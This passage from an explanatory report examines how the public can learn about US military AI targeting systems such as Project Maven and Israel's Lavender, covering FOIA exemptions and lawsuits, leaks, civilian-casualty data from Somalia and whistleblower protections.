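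Each agency has 20 working days to reply, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but difficult requests often take years. An agency must make a reasonable search, but it does not have to create new records, so if nobody has calculated a system's error rate in cities, the agency has no figure to release. Congress also allows several intelligence agencies, including the NGA, to leave certain operational files out of their searches.

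If an agency refuses, the researcher has at least 90 days to appeal to a higher official there. If it refuses again or misses its deadline, she can sue in federal court, where the agency has to justify what it withheld. It submits sworn declarations from officials, usually with an index that lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Her lawyers have to challenge those reasons without having read the documents.

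The table shows the four exemptions she would be most likely to meet.

| Exemption | What it protects | How it might cover the test reports | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | An error rate in cities reveals a weakness | The agency can still release the test's date and whether the system passed |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | One defense law covers military technical data that needs an export license | A pass or fail is arguably not technical data |
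| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Palantir's designs, and tests the company ran itself | Military testers, not the company, produced these results |
| 5 | Internal advice before a decision | Staff views on whether to field a new version | Measurements are facts rather than advice |

Most of the requester's replies rely on the rule that an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. But the agency can withhold a passage if even one exemption applies, so the requester has to defeat every exemption it claims. The exemptions also overlap. The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) records that, in a 2025 case about intelligence agencies buying Americans' private data, the judge found the government's arguments under Exemptions 1 and 3 "similar".

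Judges are supposed to decide these disputes afresh, but in practice they give substantial weight to officials' predictions about national security and ask only whether the explanation is detailed, plausible and free of signs of bad faith. A judge may read the withheld pages in private, but few judges will overrule military officials on what might help an enemy. The mosaic argument also makes it easier for officials to give a plausible explanation.

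### The 5,000 pages on Project Maven

One request shows how slow this can be. On March 6, 2018, Sam Biddle, a reporter for The Intercept, asked for records of Project Maven's use of Google technology. The Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and withheld them all (Biddle, The Intercept, 2019). It relied mainly on a statute about "critical infrastructure security information". Lisa Hershman, an acting senior official, had signed a one-sentence finding that the law covered Project Maven's "infrastructure, technical, and program information". The Intercept published the finding as *Department of Defense Project Maven FOIA Determination* (2019).

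Biddle sued in May 2023. The government then obtained three extensions, according to the docket for *Biddle v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Judge Timothy Kelly ruled on September 13, 2024, six and a half years after the request.

Kelly's *Memorandum Order* sharply criticizes the Pentagon's declaration, which devoted a few short paragraphs to 5,000 pages and never identified the infrastructure in question. The closest it came was a warning that an adversary could learn about the department's "approach to artificial intelligence development and implementation", but Kelly observed that "an 'approach' is not usually considered 'infrastructure'". He also doubted the Pentagon's two-sentence assurance that it had checked every line and found nothing meaningful to release.

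The statute covers only "sensitive but unclassified" information, and the Pentagon argued no other exemption in its motion. The Pentagon was therefore withholding thousands of pages about its best-known AI project without asking the judge to find that any were classified.

Even so, Kelly did not order the release of any pages. He denied both sides' motions and let the Pentagon try again, asserting all its exemptions at once. He could have ruled that it had raised some of them too late, but declined because of the "potentially important national security interests at stake". No later ruling appears to have been reported.

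An agency's second attempt to justify secrecy can succeed if it explains itself better. In April 2026, after extra briefing, a judge upheld the Commerce Department's secrecy about proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies. The department had identified specific harms, such as revealing intelligence targets, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). The Pentagon could similarly point to particular weaknesses in Maven. Doing so would at least require an official to read and consider each page, which is one reason courts demand detailed declarations.

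CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in July 2026 for broad authority to withhold controlled unclassified information. If Congress grants this authority, the Pentagon would no longer have to convince a judge that an approach to AI is infrastructure to withhold records about it.

### When an agency won't say whether records exist

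An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a reporter asked for records of the CIA's efforts to suppress the story, the CIA replied that even the existence of such records was secret. This refusal is sometimes reasonable. If the Pentagon denied having test reports for drones that don't exist but refused to comment on secret ones that do, anyone could identify the real programs by asking about enough drones.

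A Glomar response fails if the government has already officially acknowledged that the records exist. It has done so for a classified report on Maven, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), which the inspector general's website lists with instructions for requesting it under FOIA. An official could withhold the report's contents but could hardly refuse to say whether it exists.

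The main precedent came from a lawsuit over records of CIA drone strikes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested them in 2010, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. By then its director had publicly praised the strikes' precision, and President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser later discussed the strikes in public too. In *ACLU v. CIA*, decided in March 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could no longer plausibly deny any interest in drones.

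The ACLU won the argument but gained very little from it. The CIA admitted holding records but withheld them under other exemptions. In 2016, the same court upheld the CIA's refusal to release legal memos and compilations of data on the strikes, including how many people they had killed.

*New York Times v. Department of Justice* produced more. In April 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of a 2010 memo on whether the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda whom a drone killed in Yemen in 2011. Officials had defended the killing in speeches, and the Justice Department had released a paper with much the same legal reasoning, so the court held that the government could no longer keep that reasoning secret. The memo came out that June, with much of the intelligence about al-Awlaki blacked out.

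Later rulings narrowed both victories. In 2015, the New York court let the government withhold other legal memos on targeted killing. In 2020, it held that a tweet by President Trump about payments to Syrian rebels had not officially acknowledged a covert program. The Washington court ruled in 2021 that a State Department spokesperson's remarks did not prevent the CIA from giving a Glomar response about the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Glomar responses still sometimes fail. In one case on a Department of Justice list of FOIA rulings, a Massachusetts court sided with the ACLU's local affiliate and required agencies to confirm or deny that they held records.

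A requester who wants the contents of a record can rely on an earlier disclosure only if it was official and at least as specific as the information she wants. Stanley's testimony that AI is often more accurate than an analyst would help her show that the Pentagon has made some comparison, but it would not entitle her to the numbers. Press reports of Maven's 60% accuracy rate would not either, unless an official had released that figure, because a leak is not official acknowledgment.

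### What suits over AI records have produced

The clearest victory was against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend policy, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In its first year, the commission received more than 100 briefings and held no public meetings. EPIC sued on September 27, 2019. According to EPIC, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was subject to FOIA, and on June 1, 2020 that it also had to open its meetings. The parties settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021).

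The commission released 14 batches of records between January 2020 and February 2021, including working-group papers, members' emails and an internal report that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The rulings came early enough for the public to watch the commission debate its final report, which it approved in March 2021. But the commission wrote recommendations and did not operate weapons, so its files were unlikely to include a detector's error rate.

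In March 2024, the ACLU asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for its recent studies of how it uses AI and how that use affects civil liberties. On April 25, the ACLU sued the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2024). One of the documents in dispute is an evaluation of the NSA's AI by its own inspector general and the Pentagon's. The ACLU (2024) described the case as ongoing that May, and there seem to be no reports of an outcome since.

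The Intercept got further by asking for contracts. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, it sued and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that each deal was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to brief officials on their models' performance and to forecast risks. The Pentagon could give them test datasets and brief them on military operations. A later amendment allowed OpenAI's engineers to work alongside combat commands.

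These details are useful partly because other requesters can use them to decide what to ask for. If a company has briefed the Pentagon on its model's performance, there are probably slides. But the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment, so outsiders know that the contract covers oversight without knowing what it requires. As of September, The Intercept was still waiting for equivalent documents on the other companies' classified work.

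One disclosure led to a dispute over whether the released version of OpenAI's contract was final. That version called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a military request. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the version was not final. OpenAI says it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" phrase and never agreed to it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) notes that the outlet had requested only final contracts, that the released copy was not marked as a draft, and that OpenAI signed a paper on February 6 agreeing to a version with the same number.

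The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The final text would probably show whether it did. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text under it.

Requests that come closer to test results have done worse. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a company more than $100,000 in connection with a generative AI test, but the files it released were largely redacted. The headline of 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* calls them "Just Whole Pages of Redactions". Even civilian agencies resist disclosing records about their AI. In October 2026, a judge ruled partly for and partly against the tax service in a dispute over "data cards" for its AI models, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. The tax service could not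 rely on Exemption 1 or a defense technical-data law to justify withholding them.

Requesters can reasonably expect a lawsuit to produce some policies, contracts and legal memos, though often late and with gaps. Officials tend to discuss these in public, which weakens the case for withholding them, and judges are well placed to assess claims about legal reasoning. Lawsuits are less likely to produce error rates, because a plausible warning that an enemy could exploit them is usually enough to keep them secret, and judges can't easily tell whether the warning is exaggerated.

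One large exception came in December 2021, when The New York Times published findings from more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The reporter Azmat Khan had obtained them through records requests and lawsuits that began in 2017. The assessments described in detail how the military had misidentified targets and failed to notice civilians, and Khan visited the sites of many strikes to check the assessments. This is probably the closest FOIA has come to producing performance data on American air strikes. Because the files covered only reported harm, they could not be used to calculate what share of all strikes went wrong.

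### Could a lawsuit open the Minab files?

No one appears to have sued for records of the Minab school strike. The closest case is a suit The Intercept filed on November 13, 2026, over the Pentagon's shifting count of American casualties in the Iran war. According to *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally* (Valdez, 2026), the news site had requested records in August and the government stopped responding.

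A request for the Minab report would be easy to write, because U.S. Central Command's *Freedom of Information Act* page lists civilian casualty reports and operational investigations among the records the command holds. Khan's lawsuit for records of the August 2021 Kabul strike is an encouraging precedent. She obtained parts of Central Command's investigation, which showed how confirmation bias had led officers to mistake an aid worker for a terrorist, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Her article appeared in January 2023, about 16 months after the strike. On the same schedule, the public would see parts of the Minab investigation in mid-2027.

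Obtaining the Minab report could take much longer. In March 2019, the reporter Nick Turse requested the military's review of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia. The request was still in court in 2025, in the case that led to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*. The Pentagon had also admitted its mistake in Kabul before Khan's article, but officials have not clearly accepted responsibility for Minab. Requesters who want to know about AI should ask for Maven's logs as well as the report.

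### Suing over the harm itself

A lawsuit for damages could in theory obtain more than a FOIA request. Plaintiffs could demand documents from Palantir, which does not have to answer records requests because it is a private company, and question its engineers under oath. Few such lawsuits over military operations reach that stage.

To sue, a plaintiff must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone whose records request was denied qualifies easily, but someone who thinks the NSA's software has wrongly flagged her messages probably doesn't, because she can't prove that it did without the agency's secret files. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to a surveillance program because the lawyers and activists suing could not show that the government would intercept their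 communications.

A parent who lost a child at Minab could easily show an injury but would face other barriers. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Families sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's computerized air-defense system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that the law shields the government from claims over wartime combat, and it extended that protection to the contractors. Palantir would surely cite the ruling. In 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen, saying that judges should not second-guess such military decisions. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, called congressional oversight "a joke", though she agreed with the result.

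If a case survived all this, the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege. The head of a department must formally claim it, and the judge must find a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The plaintiff then cannot use the evidence, however badly they need it. If the case cannot continue without that evidence, or without risking exposing the secret, the judge dismisses it. The privilege can apply even to widely reported information. In 2022, the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland that journalists and a European court had already described. The government could use the same argument to keep a Palantir engineer from confirming what newspapers had reported about Maven.

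The Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. They asked for the accident report, and the Air Force claimed that releasing it would endanger national security. The Court accepted the claim without reading the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields and contained very little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It held that the Air Force had not committed fraud because its claim could have referred to the workings of the plane itself.

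## What has the public learned from leaks?

Most of what outsiders know about how well targeting software works came from people who had no permission to discuss it or would speak only anonymously. The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017, but insiders revealed Google's part in it, the project's real purpose and many of its early failures. Their disclosures range from copied secret documents to one person's memory of a conversation, so some deserve much more trust than others.

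### Google's part in Project Maven

In early 2018, Google employees learned that their company was supplying software to Project Maven, and some of them told the technology site Gizmodo, which published the story that March. Google confirmed its involvement but said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". Democracy Now! reported that more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) gives a figure above 4,000, probably because more people signed later.

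Google had told its staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal emails leaked to reporters in May put the initial value at $15 million and showed that the sales team hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

The argument about Maven's purpose took eight years to settle. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview about her book, Katrina Manson recalls that people used to say publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. She says she can trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, adds that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020. The Google employees who protested were right about where the project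 was going, but their protest affected Google's contract much more than Maven itself.

### The Drone Papers

In October 2015, The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a set of secret military slides about drone strikes between 2011 and 2013. Some of them covered Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom only 35 were the intended targets. The Intercept's source said the military counted the others as enemies unless evidence later cleared them, so the slides don't show how many were civilians.

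The Pentagon refused to discuss classified documents but did not call the leaked ones fake. The later conviction of Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, made it nearly certain that they were real.

The slides contain little about AI, because they predate Maven and mostly concern finding people through their phones. But they are better evidence than most of the later leaks about AI, because they include the total number of people killed. Dividing 35 by 200 shows that fewer than one in five of the dead were people the military had set out to kill. No leak has yet provided the figures for a similar calculation about Maven.

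### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known claims about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to bomb. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services.

Israeli officials had already boasted about the Gospel's speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, 730 times the earlier rate. Abraham's sources added details the officials had left out. They said, for example, that each target's file estimated how many civilians an attack would kill.

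In April 2024, +972 reported on Lavender, software that scored individual people rather than buildings. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, and then let officers act on the list with very little review. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval", as quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

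If these numbers are right, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there, and one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours. But the sources did not say how many people on the list Israel tried to kill.

A more serious problem with the 10% figure is that it depends on who counts as a militant, although a random sample of several hundred would be large enough to give a decent estimate. One source complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defense workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the term as loosely, they could have counted civil defense workers as correct matches, and the true error rate would be higher than 10%.

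The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the reported system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, in which a colonel from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find Hamas operatives.

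Other reporting partly corroborates the rest. The Guardian published its own account of the Lavender testimony, but it relied on the same six officers. The New York Times independently interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that Israel had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That supports what +972's sources said about Israel's tolerance for civilian deaths, but the 20-second and 10% figures still rest on the original interviews.

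### Manson's book on Project Maven

The fullest account of an American system is Manson's *Project Maven*, published in March 2026. She interviewed insiders and opponents more than 200 times, according to the publisher's page for the book (W. W. Norton, 2026). Some of her sources shared information openly rather than leaking it in the ordinary sense. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, talked to her every Friday for a year and agreed to be named, and the Army gave her an unclassified demonstration.

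Her book comes closer than any official publication to providing the error rates under different conditions that a reviewer would ask for. According to The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), early algorithms labeled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The table lists the figures that reviewers and reporters have quoted from the book.

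| Setting | Reported performance | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | How many real people and vehicles the software missed |
| Unfamiliar terrain, first models | Under 30% accurate, at times under 10% | Where, and with which version |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | A definition of success |
| Philippines, against green jungle | 30% success | The number of images tested |
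| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | Ten false detections per square kilometer | The number of correct detections in the same area |

The Ukrainian figure shows how much the missing information matters. If a square kilometer contained ten Russian vehicles and the software found them all, half the alerts there would be false. If it contained one vehicle and the software found it, ten of the 11 alerts would be false.

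The book also reports successes. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the path of a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. But the team chose the footage and ran the test after the event, so the result doesn't show how often Maven could detect people that quickly.

Kraus wonders whether Manson sometimes got a curated view, since military leaders like to control what people learn about their projects. Cukor had reasons to care how the story was told. Colleagues had accused him of favoring Palantir, which he denies, and according to The Economist, the Marine Corps reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture. But the people who built Maven had little to gain by admitting that it falsely detected school buses in the sky, so their accounts of its failures are probably more reliable than their accounts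 of its successes.

Jon Bateman worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Maven began and was briefed on it, so he can vouch for some of the book. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, he praises how well the book captures the urgency and the technical and bureaucratic obstacles of the time, but he does not vouch for particular error rates.

Much of the public record on Maven depends on Manson's reporting. She also wrote the 2024 Bloomberg article that gave Maven's accuracy as about 60%, so similar figures published elsewhere may all come from her work. She had few competitors. David notes in *Command & Deploy*, a review of her book, that Maven's budget is classified and that its records are closed to FOIA requests. The claim about FOIA slightly overstates the law, since the 2024 ruling in Biddle's lawsuit left that question open.

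### The Barisha strike

Manson's book also changed what is known about a strike that reporters had been investigating for years. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. About 300 meters away, near the village of Barisha, helicopters attacked a van carrying three men. Two of them died, and their friend Barakat, a farm worker, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were on their way home from an olive press.

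NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the Pentagon insisted the two men were combatants, although it had found no weapons. NPR later obtained the military's confidential files through a lawsuit and found that troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the airstrikes, which weakens the claim that the men showed hostility by failing to stop. The Pentagon's only evidence that they were fighters was the troops' split-second judgment. NPR (2023) reported that Representative Sara Jacobs responded with a bill to require a new investigation. The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

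Nobody outside the military knew that AI was involved until Manson's book came out. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, retells her account. According to that account, most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

Barisha would count as a success on a test of object detection, because the software found a vehicle that was there. The dispute is about who was inside, which an object detector cannot determine. But the commander could not have attacked a van that nobody had noticed. Even a complete set of Maven's error rates would not have revealed this kind of problem, in which a correct detection gives people seconds to make a decision they may get wrong.

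### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

Shabibi's November 2026 investigation also tried to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, mostly through local reports. Manson had reported that Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The death rates below are calculated from the totals in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

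| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so the change could easily be due to chance.

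Maven might have contributed to both increases, since its builders wanted to find more targets and find them faster. But the rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. According to The Nation, commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Other agencies also had a smaller role in vetting attacks.

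About 15 of the 24 months before Maven's arrival fell under the stricter rules, and all 24 months afterward fell under the looser ones. So the study's comparison would show a jump in strikes and deaths even if the software had no effect.

The software may have done nothing for a while. Manson reports that the detections flickered on and off so distractingly that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. According to Kraus, the operators disconnected the software and only later found some use for it, so part of the "after" period involved very little AI.

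The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole campaign, estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the military admits to five. Airwars relies on local people to report deaths, so changes in reporting can look like changes in harm.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that drawing firm conclusions about AI is "nigh impossible" without knowing which strikes used it. The Intercept published his article as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is accurate about the order of events but easy to misread as saying that AI caused the rise. The study's data show no sign of the reduction in harm that Maven's advocates promised, but they don't rule one out, because more people might have died under the new rules without the software.

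Palantir answered that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but it gave no figures. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules.

### The missing count of Maven strikes

Outsiders cannot run that test because the number of strikes Maven has assisted remains classified, according to Shabibi. The military itself may not have a reliable count.

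In February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

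If the command cannot tell whether AI helped choose a target, it has no basis for ruling AI out. It would also struggle to count the targets AI helped choose, even for a senator with every clearance. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

Repeating the Somalia study would now be harder. According to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it reported at least 104 strikes in the country by December 1, 2026.

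### How far to trust a leak

People who talk to reporters are not representative of everyone who works with military AI. The Google employees and several of the Lavender officers were disturbed by what they had seen, and Cukor was proud of what he had built. An operator who finds Maven adequate but unremarkable has little reason to contact a reporter. Leaks therefore tend to describe disasters and breakthroughs, and counting them does not show how often either happens.

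When sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether two news stories rely on the same person, or whether that person saw the evidence or only heard about it. The anonymous explanations of Minab shifted from human error in March to heavy reliance on AI in September, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from new findings and how much from new sources.

Technical details also disappear as people repeat a claim. Somebody in the Israeli army presumably wrote down how the Lavender check defined an error. An officer remembered "10%", a reporter published it, and hundreds of articles have since repeated it without the definition. Official statements also leave out such details. Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", but this figure combines the two kinds of decision, so readers can't tell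 how many targets were chosen and how many were dismissed.

A leaked document usually deserves more weight than an interview, because it was written for colleagues, not the public. Interviews are most convincing when people admit something that makes them look bad, or when people with opposing interests agree. Official denials need the same scrutiny. They deserve more weight when officials release records that outsiders can check, which neither Israel nor Central Command has done.

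### What the disclosures cost

Some leaked facts could help an enemy. Airwars reports that Maven has struggled with snow, dense foliage and decoys. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on a camera lens sometimes made Maven's algorithms lose track of a ship, which would interest the Chinese navy. The military may have fixed these weaknesses since, but a reporter cannot always know that before publishing. In the Drone Papers case, prosecutors said that some of the documents Hale leaked had turned up in material for Islamic State fighters.

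Disclosure can also do harm by slowing down useful technology. Maven played no part in the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021, but according to Kraus, one member of the Maven team blamed the Google protests for the strike. The team member argued that the victims would have lived if the project had put AI on drone video sooner. This is possible but speculative. Maven kept using Google's algorithms for a time after the company left, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take over the work. To prevent the strike, the team would also have had to finish a reliable detector in time, and the people watching the video would have had to believe it.

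The Pentagon closed Maven's records soon after the Google story became national news, so the leak may have made later official disclosure less likely.

But many of the most important disclosures gave an enemy almost nothing to use. Knowing that Google wrote some of the code, that Maven was meant for targeting from the start, or that an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds reviewing a name would not help an enemy decide where to place a launcher. No official channel had revealed these things. Two military reviews and a successful lawsuit did not bring Maven's role in the Barisha case to public attention. A book did so seven years later.

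Occasionally a leak only speeds up a disclosure that the law already requires. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties reached the public through the press in August 2026. In the report, the Pentagon admitted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. The report had been due on May 1, so it should already have been public for three months.

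## How far does the law protect whistleblowers?

Suppose an office tells commanders that its classified targeting model mislabels 5% of the objects it examines, but an engineer on the program finds a rate of 30% in the field logs. Her manager takes no interest. If she gives the logs to a reporter, as Daniel Hale did with the Drone Papers, she could go to prison. Federal law provides safer ways to report the problem and forbids her bosses to punish her for using them, but the rules depend on who employs her.

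| If she is | She may tell | Protected subjects | Who decides whether her bosses retaliated | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service member | Any member of Congress, an inspector general, her chain of command, military auditors and investigators | Anything lawful, if she tells Congress or an inspector general; otherwise mainly lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and dangers to public health or safety | An inspector general investigates, then the head of her service decides | A corrected record, with any lost rank or pay |
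| A defense contractor's employee | Congress, an inspector general, GAO, Pentagon contract managers, law enforcement, a court, or her company's own investigators | Similar wrongdoing, mostly if it concerns a Pentagon contract or Pentagon money | The Pentagon's inspector general investigates and the department decides, but she can then sue | Her job, back pay and damages |
| An intelligence employee or contractor | Her supervisors, the agency's head, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence, or the intelligence committees | Lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and dangers to public health and safety | An inspector general investigates, but the agency's head has the last word | Whatever correction the agency accepts |

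A separate law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, covers civilian employees of the Army and other parts of the Pentagon outside the intelligence agencies. Under this law, an independent board hears retaliation cases.

### How the rules differ

Service members can talk to the widest range of people about the widest range of subjects. Section 1034 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*, forbids anyone to restrict a service member "in communicating with a Member of Congress or an Inspector General". The right does not cover unlawful communications, and the section does not explain how to share classified information lawfully. If the engineer is an Air Force captain, she could probably show the logs to a cleared aide of the Senate Armed Services Committee in a secure room, but she would be committing a crime if she emailed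 them to her senator. In her first message, she would be safest saying only that she has a concern about a program and needs a secure place to discuss it.

A whistleblower might hesitate to give her name. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth told senior officers that he would end anonymous complaints to inspectors general. Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers in both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowers.

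Contractors' employees have the best remedy, under section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Contractor employees*. If the Pentagon rejects an employee's retaliation complaint or does not act within 210 days, she can sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure.

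But the section does not cover an intelligence agency's contractors when they make disclosures about that agency's activities. If Maven belongs to the NGA, as The New York Times reported, a Palantir engineer who works on it may have to rely on the weaker intelligence rules.

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service history, describes how Congress and the White House slowly built protections for intelligence whistleblowers. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a route to Congress but, despite its name, did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it in 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19. Two years later, Congress wrote the ban into Title 50, in section 3234 for jobs and section 3341 for security clearances. Contractors did not get equivalent protection until 2018, five years after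 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's secrets and said the official channels did not protect people like him.

Section 3234 protects disclosures to the intelligence committees but does not list the armed services committees, which oversee military operations. An NGA engineer who thinks a model is endangering a military campaign therefore lacks clear protection if she takes her concern to the armed services committees.

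### Would a bad error rate count?

The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that she is right, not proof. But the software problem she reports still has to fall under laws written mainly to address crime, waste and abuse.

No statute sets a maximum error rate for a targeting model, so a 30% error rate does not in itself break the law. Knowingly giving commanders a false figure might. But the 5% figure could be an honest result from desert tests that nobody repeated when the fighting moved to cities. In that case "mismanagement" fits better, and the intelligence rules are broader than the others on this point because Congress removed the word "gross" from them in 2022. The whistleblower could also argue that the model endangers public safety, though it is unclear whether the "public" includes foreign civilians who live near a target.

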